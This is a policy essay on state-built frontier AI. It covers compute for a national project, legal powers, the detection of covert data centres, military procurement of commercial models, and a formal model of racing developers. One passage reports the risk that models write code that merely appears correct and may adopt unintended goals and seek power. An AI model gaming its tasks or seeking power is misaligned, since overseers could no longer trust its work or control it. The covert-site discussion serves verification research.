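Berg and Ho also give several reasons they could be too optimistic. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project and cut off its chip supply at the same time. Such a large chip order could raise prices. Developers also normally do smaller trial runs before a huge training run, and these take time however many chips are available.

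Events since July 2025 have supported their assumptions about money and chips. The four companies plan to spend well above the Apollo figure, though some of the money will go abroad. Epoch AI estimates that computing power equal to 660,000 H100s was roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million H100 equivalents. So 27 million in the United States alone by the end of 2027 looks plausible.

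The pooling has not happened. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 400 times less than the imagined national run. Rival companies own the chips and use many of them to serve customers and run experiments. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing and bring future growth forward by about a year. A project that began in January 2027 would have twelve months to take over the chips, connect them and do trial runs. The end of 2027 therefore no longer looks realistic, though the hardware may well exist by then.

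### Getting the companies' computers and staff

The government's main legal tool would be the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. It also gives the president some power to allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the government might use these powers to take so much computing for its own project that nobody else could do a frontier training run. The companies would remain private, but the effect would be close to nationalisation. She adds that this is a literal reading of the Act, and that lawyers dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

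Governments often use the milder powers. According to Berg and Ho, the Act was used more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, and the Manhattan Project had a similar power to have its orders filled first. They also believe the Act would let the government requisition power plants. This is doubtful, because the Act's powers to requisition property lapsed in the 1950s. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Even a lawful seizure would require compensation, which would be enormous for a leading AI company. Congress must also renew the Act's main powers periodically, which gives it some control over how a president uses them.

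The Act excludes contracts of employment, so the government might use it to order a company to supply computing time, but not to stop its researchers from resigning the day the order arrived. This is a strong practical reason for the partnership that Aschenbrenner expects, in which researchers keep their employer, colleagues and shares. The Act would also help such a partnership by giving competing companies some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on defence work.

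These powers would make a project faster but harder to hide. Customers would lose computing time they had paid for, and a company that objected could go to court.

### What would give a hidden project away

Most research on finding secret AI projects comes from people who want to enforce an international agreement. Many of their methods would also help find an agency that was racing in secret, although inspections need the host country's consent.

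Nvidia and the makers of its servers keep sales records that could help expose a secret data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres need many other specialised parts, whose suppliers could also reveal a hidden site. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents (a measure that counts other chips by how many H100s they would replace) into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time. These chips may have gone to many buyers, so the estimate is only a rough ceiling on what one secret Chinese project could have obtained through smuggling.

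A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Analysts who study a country's power grid might notice such a load. An agency could avoid the grid by generating its own electricity, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers are powerful enough. However, almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. The site must release that heat into air or water, and infrared images might show it.

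Building work is also difficult to conceal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the growth of the largest sites from space. An agency could try to avoid satellites by building under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site large enough for a frontier model might stay completely hidden once it was running. Other countries would be more likely to find it during construction or maintenance, by watching cable-laying ships and the yards that make the parts. Maintenance is also the main engineering problem, since large training runs need a lot of hands-on repairs. Technicians could reach the machines much more easily in a mine or tunnel, and the builders could pass the digging off as mining. But an underground site may be easier to detect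 once built. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists vibrations from fans and compressors, noise and electromagnetic emissions among the signs, though instruments that detect them are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a whole country.

Dividing the chips among small sites would make them harder to find because small data centres are much more common than large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. Someone looking for a 130-megawatt cluster would have fairly few places to check. If the agency split it into fourteen sites of just over 9 megawatts each, they would be hidden among thousands of other data centres, as well as large hospitals, cold stores and other buildings that use power day and night. But the sites would have to exchange data during training, and intelligence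 services that monitor network traffic might recognise the pattern.

An agency may find it easiest to hide an AI project in a data centre that is already publicly known. Satellites can show how large a building is and roughly how much heat it gives off, but not which model its computers are training. If an American agency rented part of a company's cluster under a classified contract, a foreign analyst would see nothing new. The company's managers and some of its engineers would know about the project, so its secrecy would depend on them.

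People have often revealed secret projects. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Spies inside the Manhattan Project later supplied the details. Silence would be a weaker clue in AI, because the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret. But if several hundred well-known researchers left their jobs within a few months, former colleagues and recruiters would talk about it.

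### How large a secret project could be

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published the most explicit estimates of how many chips a secret project could have. It made them for Plan A, a proposed agreement under which the United States and China would control the supply of chips and slow down AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the group expects inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because they are in giant data centres or appear in customer records. A single project with all of the other 1.5% would have had about 330,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. In a part of its scenario set in 2029, the group assumes a secret project with about 500,000, out of 200 million worldwide.

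The table compares hidden clusters of different sizes. The last two columns assume a 100-day training run in which each GPU runs as efficiently as DeepSeek's did when training V3.

| Hidden cluster | H100 equivalents | Power if all are H100s | FLOP in 100 days | Compared with the largest runs of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size in the underwater study | 100,000 | 130 MW | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 times |
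| 1.5% of the world's chips, end of 2025 | 330,000 | 430 MW | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 times |
| AI Futures Project's assumption for 2029 | 500,000 | 650 MW | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 times |
| All chips smuggled to China by 2025 (median) | 660,000 | 860 MW | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 times |

On these figures, a hidden project could plausibly have matched the largest public training runs of 2025. Keeping up would have been harder, because a company at the frontier keeps adding chips and does many experiments between its large runs, while a secret project would risk discovery with every new delivery of chips.

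There are no good estimates of how soon others would find a covert project. The AI Futures Project is very confident of detection only by 2040, when it expects better lie detectors and new ways of checking what computers are doing. Without these, it is less sure, but still thinks other countries would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100 equivalents. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

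Better methods would let a project hide more easily. Suppose that each year developers find ways to reach a given level of ability with a third of the computing. A run that needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 1.9 × 10²⁵ three years later. About 6,500 H100s could do that in 100 days, drawing around 8 megawatts, and thousands of ordinary sites each draw at least that much. But the agency's model would only match the best of three years earlier, unless it had a method of its own, because its rivals would have used the same improvements on far larger clusters. This is why the AI Futures Project expects a secret effort to progress slowly. Plan A relies on more computing, instead of research into better methods, for the progress it does allow, because methods can leak to a secret project, while extra chips in a known data centre do not help it.

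The size of a hidden cluster matters mainly in comparison with everyone else's computing power. With 100,000 GPUs, an agency would have about 0.05% of the computing power in the 2029 scenario. If an international agreement had dismantled most of the world's other clusters, the same 100,000 GPUs could put the agency in the lead.

### Where things stood in late 2026

By the end of 2026 the American government was much more involved in AI than when Aschenbrenner made his forecast, but neither of its two most prominent new efforts was a project to build a frontier model. On 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the CIA and the NSA. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's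 chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. The force's job is to coordinate policy, although it sounds like the start of the project in the original argument.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should deal with the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, says that the Force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. One member is to set up a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. On 3 December, officials and six companies agreed on dates for internal controls and outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord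 on Thursday* (2026). The Justice Department has a linked task force, but its job is to coordinate investigations, prosecutions and legal advice, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. These arrangements are much closer to control without ownership than to a Manhattan Project.

Some other governments have openly paid for national models that are not military or intelligence projects. In 2025, public universities and a state-funded computing centre in Switzerland released Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights trained on about 15 trillion word-pieces. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around 80 times less than the largest runs of that year. South Korea has gone further and chosen teams of companies to build models close to the world's best.

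The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which Trump created in November 2025, is the American programme that officials most often compare to the Manhattan Project. It aims to double the productivity of American research by giving scientists better AI tools. The department plans to connect its supercomputers, AI systems and scientific instruments in a single platform. The models it trains are for specialised scientific work. The programme took on 297 projects in its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). One helps engineers design fusion power plants, another produces models for 3D-printed alloys, and a third forecasts river flows and temperatures.

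GovCIO Media's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI-enabled research* lists the War Department and the Department of Homeland Security among the mission's members. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* states that the platform will cover classified systems, including those of the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. An agency might use such a platform for secret AI work, although it would be short of money and computers.

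FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to models. Together, the four highest-spending technology companies spend that $7.5 billion total in less than four days. Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee instead proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding".

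Genesis's first dedicated supercomputer, Lux, opened to scientists in November 2026 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* reports that it has just over 4,000 GPUs and a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. AMD, which makes the GPUs, paid part of the cost, and only half of the machine's time goes to Genesis. Running full-time on one job at 40% of its peak speed, Lux could train DeepSeek-V3 in about five days, but one of the largest training runs of 2025 would take it two years.

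The Department of Energy (2026) has scheduled bigger machines, including two called Equinox and Solstice that it is developing with Nvidia and Oracle. In *Genesis Mission*, Myshatyn (2026) puts the combined speed of the department's supercomputers at more than 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at low precision and their power draw at about 230 megawatts. The department could use them for a serious attempt at a frontier model if it stopped most of its other scientific work. But the training run that Berg and Ho imagined for the end of 2027 would take all of the machines about four years at 40% of that speed.

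## How the American and Chinese militaries get their AI

The American and Chinese armed forces have not waited for national projects. Both already work with powerful language models, nearly all of which companies trained for ordinary customers. An armed force can get such a model in four ways:

1. It can buy access to a company's model, as the Pentagon does with Google's Gemini.
2. It can have a company adapt a model by training it further on military material. The Pentagon planned this in 2026 for its classified data.
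3. It can download an open-weight model and modify it without the company's help. Chinese military researchers made a system called ChatBIT this way from a model by Meta, the owner of Facebook.
4. It can train a model from nothing. The Air Force laboratory that owned Condor did this on a small scale with its program for reading damaged text.

An agency is a state builder only if it takes the fourth route. There is no public evidence that either military has taken this route to build a large language model, although a secret programme would not appear in public contracts, testimony or research papers.

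### GenAI.mil and its suppliers

The Pentagon signed its main AI contracts in July 2025. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI each received one worth up to $200 million to help the armed forces use agentic AI, meaning models that carry out tasks in several steps. The contracts total at most $800 million, roughly the cost of renting the GPUs for one of the largest training runs of 2025. For that money the Pentagon got help from four companies that had already trained leading models at their own expense.

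Most American military personnel use these models through GenAI.mil, a secure website that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the first model on it. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three can handle sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon intends ChatGPT Mil for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Anthropic's Claude was due to join them until the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on military use.

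Even buying AI took the US military time. ChatGPT Mil arrived more than thirteen months after OpenAI's contract, and *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing.

The number of users rose quickly, though the published figures don't all count the same thing. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, gives 80,000 at the launch and 1.5 million "daily users" in mid-June. The second figure probably counts everyone who had ever logged in. Only a month earlier, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, had told Congress that the site had just over 1.2 million users (Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*). At the end of June he said it had 1.7 million (Edwards (2026), *Cameron Stanley*). The latest figure, from September, is more than 2 million users in one week, which would be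 about two-thirds of everyone eligible (Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

These users don't get everything a paying civilian gets. One American official told a reporter in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official couldn't connect other programs to GenAI.mil or build agents there. But Stanley counted more than 60,000 agents by May and 100,000 by the end of June. Most of these are probably chat assistants with fixed instructions, such as one that answers questions about the law of armed conflict. The official wanted something that could work inside an email inbox.

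A military can use a powerful AI in a war without building one. On classified networks, the American armed forces use companies' models through other software, notably the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting program from the American company Palantir. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks of the war with Iran. Smaller firms such as Ask Sage sell ways to run off-the-shelf models on confidential data. Ask Sage's founder told Fortune (2026) that this market was worth about $2 billion.

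### Training on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported a Pentagon plan to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that until then models could read such data but not be trained on it. Training on a document, unlike reading it, changes a model's weights, which may then retain some of the contents.

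OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* repeats MIT Technology Review's warning of "unique security risks". For example, a user might get the model to repeat a secret they aren't cleared to see. Engineers can't reliably delete a single fact from a trained model's weights, so the Pentagon would have to guard every copy of the model as closely as the classified documents.

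The training would happen in data centres that the government has approved for classified work. Each would hold a copy of a company's model alongside the classified data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon planned to test the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

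This plan belongs to the second route because the company would already have done the initial training, which is the expensive part. But each time the company released a better model, someone would have to repeat the classified training on it, so the Pentagon would still depend on the company.

### The Pentagon's "own" language models

Several news reports in the same month, relying on an interview Stanley gave Bloomberg, claimed that the Pentagon was building its own language models to replace Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) first reports that the Pentagon "is working to develop alternatives" to Anthropic's tools, which sounds like building them, but the next paragraph describes efforts to "install a different large-language model".

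eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* gives a longer quotation. Stanley said that the Pentagon was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments", LLMs being large language models, and that engineering work on them had begun. In this sentence the government owns the environments, meaning the computers and networks, and not the models. Engineers have plenty to do before commercial software will run on a classified network, so his remark about engineering doesn't imply training either. Stanley also expected to need more than a month to start the switch. This is a plausible time for an installation but a very short one for designing, training and testing a frontier model.

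The Pentagon's later actions fit the reading that its "own" models were commercial ones on government machines. Since the start of March, it had been asking 25 "power users" to compare rival companies' models, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Emil Michael, its technology chief, told reporters that by 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other companies' models (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok as replacements.

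### What the armed forces made themselves

Brookings' *GAMECHANGER* is a case study of an AI search tool the Pentagon built that gives staff quicker access to government policies. The tool worked only after officials made a series of special accommodations for it, and Brookings concluded that the Pentagon needed to become far better at developing, buying and adopting software.

The Air Force Research Laboratory opened an experimental chatbot called NIPRGPT in June 2024, and an Army AI centre made a similar one, CamoGPT. Both let personnel use outside developers' models through a government-run system. The Army blocked NIPRGPT on its own networks in 2025 over data security concerns, and the Air Force wound it down around the end of that year, as GenAI.mil was opening. CamoGPT probably also lost much of its purpose once every soldier could use Gemini.

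Soldiers still build tools, but on top of models the Pentagon has bought. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a team that built an agent for a cybersecurity task while working in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. The captain in charge said it cut the work from 100 hours to 15. The Army also developed Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions from approved guidance, in less than three months. Programs of this kind normally look up the relevant passages and give them to an existing language model along with the question, so the developers need to know the Army's work well but don't need to know how to train a model.

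### ChatBIT and lessons from American models

Chinese military researchers have published more about modifying models. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang examined a June 2024 paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers took an early version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion weights and trained it on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and wanted it to process intelligence and answer questions for people making operational decisions.

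This kind of adaptation is extremely cheap. If each record contained 500 word-pieces, which is only a guess, going through them once would have taken

6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 100,000 × 500 ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

A single data-centre GPU could do that in under three hours. Meta had trained the original model on about a trillion word-pieces, 20,000 times as many.

Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice-president, called the military records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. The comparison is a little unfair, because ChatBIT kept most of what Llama had learned. But her doubt about the results is reasonable. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they measured this or say whether the PLA had put ChatBIT into service. The paper is good evidence that PLA researchers can adapt an open-weight model,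 but very weak evidence about what the PLA uses. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta could do little to enforce them once anyone could download the weights.

In July 2026, Reuters published a larger review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which appears in NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. Reuters got most of them from the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. Many described *distillation*, where developers collect a strong model's answers and train a smaller model to imitate them. PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise computer code and then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The smaller model could run entirely inside military networks, and the unit could keep using it even if OpenAI cut off access.

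Distillation combines the first and third routes, since the researchers use a company's model for a while and end up with their own. The papers show that the technique is common among military-linked researchers. But they are weak evidence of what the PLA's best systems can do, because GPT-3.5 was already several model generations old when the unit published its paper in 2025, and the most capable projects are the least likely to appear in a journal.

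### DeepSeek in the procurement records

Chinese military buyers took an interest in DeepSeek within weeks of V3's release. Recorded Future, an American intelligence company, studied the military's purchases and patent applications. According to NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*, the company found procurement records from as early as the end of February 2025 in which Chinese companies were adopting DeepSeek's technology. Recorded Future could often tell that the military was buying generative AI models and servers, but not always what they were for.

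Later in 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement documents. Several of the procurement documents named DeepSeek, and only one named Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba (The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China’s military research*). A procurement document is better evidence than a patent or a paper because it shows that someone in the military had money to spend and wanted that particular model. It still doesn't prove that the system arrived or that soldiers rely on it. The research claims are weaker evidence still. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a planning team, but the speed doesn't show whether the analysis is right.

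Adapting a model to intelligence work can also bias it in ways that buyers may not notice. Zoe Haver, who wrote Recorded Future's study, pointed out that Chinese intelligence reports often contain the Communist Party's ideology, and that a model trained on them would produce intelligence with the same bias.

### What the Chinese state can add

These records mostly show contractors selling to the military, much as they do in the United States. But the Chinese state has more power over its suppliers. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, so DeepSeek would find it much harder than Anthropic to refuse.

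The Chinese state can also direct money, electricity and chips. Stanley told Congress that, according to experts, China had invested $150–300 billion in energy and computing for AI "in recent decades", compared with tens of billions of dollars of coordinated federal investment in the United States. He was arguing for more American spending, and "recent decades" is vague. Even the higher figure is less than half of what the four largest American technology companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

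The Chinese government cannot quickly get the country's factories to make chips that they are unable to make now. Reuters found 35 patent filings that mention Nvidia's A100, which American export rules restrict, so at least some Chinese military researchers still use foreign hardware. They may have got that hardware before the restrictions began. If Beijing gave a secret military project first claim on the country's best chips, companies such as DeepSeek would have fewer, and the military would soon have worse models to buy.

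State power may matter more for access to AI. Officials could ask a company for an unreleased model, or for help from the engineers who trained it. If a Chinese company took the lead in AI, the PLA could share that lead without training a model itself. The procurement records don't show whether this has happened.

### Why buying has won so far

The companies have already spent money that a military would otherwise have to find. Stanley told Congress that leading AI laboratories raised over $120 billion in 2025 and that private capital spending on AI infrastructure exceeded $400 billion. He concluded that the Pentagon must "leverage – not compete with" commercial innovation. Commercial customers now pay for most AI development, whereas four decades ago DARPA had to pay companies to develop parallel computers and expert systems because hardly anyone else would.

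The Pentagon is also short of AI staff. Its AI office lost senior leaders and technical staff during President Trump's cuts to the federal workforce. DefenseScoop reports that Michael sets aside "recruiting Tuesdays" to email, call and interview possible replacements. The office has trouble finding people even to install models, so it doesn't have the staff to train a frontier model.

AI models may also be out of date by the time the military can use them. Stanley has said that official permission to run new software can take up to two years, and the same delay could affect a model that the Pentagon had built. If that model fell behind, the Pentagon would have to pay for another one, whereas a buyer could switch suppliers. An agency that depended on its own model would be taking the risk that Michael described when he explained why he wanted several suppliers. He asked what would have happened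 if the Pentagon's only model "hadn't kept up with the frontier".

### What could make a military build its own

A company that supplies AI to the military can withdraw. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), Google gave up its part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, in 2018 after a revolt among its engineers. The break with Anthropic in 2026 was more serious because the armed forces were using Claude in a war. Ma (2026) reports that Michael was shocked by how much the Pentagon relied on the company.

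In both cases the Pentagon carried on with other companies, and it needed about seven months to replace Claude on nearly all its classified systems. A refusal therefore delays the Pentagon by months, as long as another leading company is willing to sell. The case for building its own AI would be much stronger if all the leading companies refused at once or kept their best models for themselves. A joint refusal is conceivable, since Axios found that executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's concerns.

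The Pentagon could fall back on open-weight models, which lag behind the best models but which nobody can withdraw once they are released. KXXV's *Military use and development of data centers* lists Nvidia and Reflection AI, two American developers of open-weight models, among the suppliers for classified networks.

War may also push the Pentagon towards owning more hardware. In making the case to Congress for AI Arsenal, a plan for government-owned data centres and GPUs, Stanley said that Iranian drones and missiles had struck at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for the plan for fiscal year 2027. The largest sites would have at least 100 megawatts each and would allow the Pentagon to "train the largest, most complex foundational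 AI models" on classified data. AI Arsenal is the closest thing in the public record to a plan for a state to build powerful AI itself.

A 100-megawatt site could run about 77,000 H100s. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, they would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a little under half the compute used in one of the largest training runs of 2025. If the Pentagon spent half of the full $29.5 billion request on GPUs at the earlier price of $40,000 each, it would have about 370,000, enough for a run twice as large as the biggest of 2025. That would put it within reach of the frontier but not ahead, because the four largest technology companies spend $29.5 billion in about 15 days.

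The Pentagon may not get the money for its AI plans, or may not own the data centres that others build on its land. In July, Lackey (2026) questioned in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* whether the plans had enough funding. In November, the Army offered developers long leases on land at nine bases, where they would build data centres with their own power plants (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). These would be commercial sites.

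Even with AI Arsenal, the Pentagon might have little reason to train a model from scratch. Classified reports cover a much narrower range of subjects than the public text language models learn from, and a model trained only on them would probably reason and write badly. Engineers would do better to take a company's model or an open-weight one and train it further on the secret material. But if the Pentagon owned several hundred thousand GPUs and then lost its AI suppliers, it would have enough hardware to train its own model and would mainly lack people who had run a training project of that size.

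## Why the builder's aims would matter: a model of racing developers

If an agency trained a leading model of its own, the agency's character could matter in two ways. The agency might take more or less *care* before the model worked, for instance by spending months on tests or skipping them. It would also decide how to *use* the model once it worked. Premise 6, that agencies care less about safety than civilian developers do, concerns care. Premise 7, that the first builder's aims shape what follows, mostly concerns use, although a builder that badly wants to win may also take more risks while building the model.

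A builder with good aims can still make a misaligned system. A charity designing medicines would use much the same training methods as a weapons laboratory, and could make the same mistakes. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that developers train models on more data than people can check and understand little of what happens inside the result. Some models write code that looks like a solution but doesn't solve the problem. He writes that it is getting easier to make a system that knows what people want, but harder to ensure that it cares. As Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*, a model may also pick up a slightly different goal from the one its developers specified and then seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal.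 Good intentions help only if they lead the builder to spend time looking for such faults and to delay using the model until they are fixed.

An aligned system can still do great harm. If a general asks for a plan to arrest the opposition, an obedient model will supply one. Its developers could train it to refuse, but they would then have to decide whose orders it should refuse and who may change that rule.

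### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal model of how much care developers take when racing to build AI. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels don't directly affect the outcome.

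A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can overtake only by going below *s* − Δ, and its AI would then succeed with a probability of just under *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. Staying behind is at least as good if

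*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

For example, if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 0.6. The second team's safety is 0.2, and it has no reason to go lower, because winning would be worth at most 0.2 to it and losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If enmity is only 0.25, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8, and the probability of disaster falls to 0.2. Halving enmity removes two-thirds of the risk without any change in the teams' ability to build AI.

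A larger lead also allows more caution. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can take every precaution. Aschenbrenner's hope that a national project would use part of its lead for safety follows the same logic.

### A rival that takes no precautions

All the teams in the paper weigh disaster in the same way. The argument about secret agencies involves a rival that ignores it and always sets *s* = 0. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider such a rival, but one is easy to add. If the careless team is second, the leader finishes first only if its own safety is below Δ. With a lead of 0.2, the probability of disaster is therefore 0.8, even though the careless team loses.

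Enmity makes no difference when the rival is careless. Even a leader that would happily let a careful rival win cannot let this one win, because disaster would be certain. The leader therefore chooses the same safety level as it would in the original model with *e* = 1, which means that losing is considered as bad as a disaster.

Premise 6 could therefore matter even if an agency never came first, but only if the agency were close behind. In the model, a leader who is ahead by 1 or more can take every precaution and still beat a careless rival. No public evidence shows that any military is that close to the leading companies in training its own models, so at present a careless agency would give those companies little reason to hurry.

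A builder can also be careless without having bad aims. Some AGI developers dismiss the risk, and one that saw no danger would set *s* = 0 and expect everything to go well.

Suppose the leader only suspects that a careless rival is working in secret. It thinks the rival exists with probability *p* and, if so, is a distance Δ behind, and that nobody else is close. If the leader takes every precaution, it succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, because the rival wins if it exists. If the leader cuts its safety to Δ, it succeeds with probability Δ whether or not the rival exists. With a lead of 0.2, cutting safety makes sense only if the leader is more than 80% sure that the rival exists. Rumours of a secret programme are therefore a poor reason to abandon precautions, although a frightened company or government might do so anyway.

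### What the teams know, and how many there are

The paper also covers races in which teams know less about one another. It draws each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters a great deal and a team gains relatively little by taking fewer safety precautions.

If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But if it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, similar reasoning gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).

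With μ = 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Total ignorance, in which a team does not know even its own capability, is the safest condition in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that position in 2013, because they knew what money and skills they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work.

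The paper's abstract claims that the danger grows as teams know more, but its results show this only in some cases. With enmity at 0.5, the race is safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own. With two teams, enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the danger is 42% if all capabilities are public and 33% if each team knows only its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team seldom wins when capability counts for a lot. If all capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks when the second team is close.

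Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and μ is high. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

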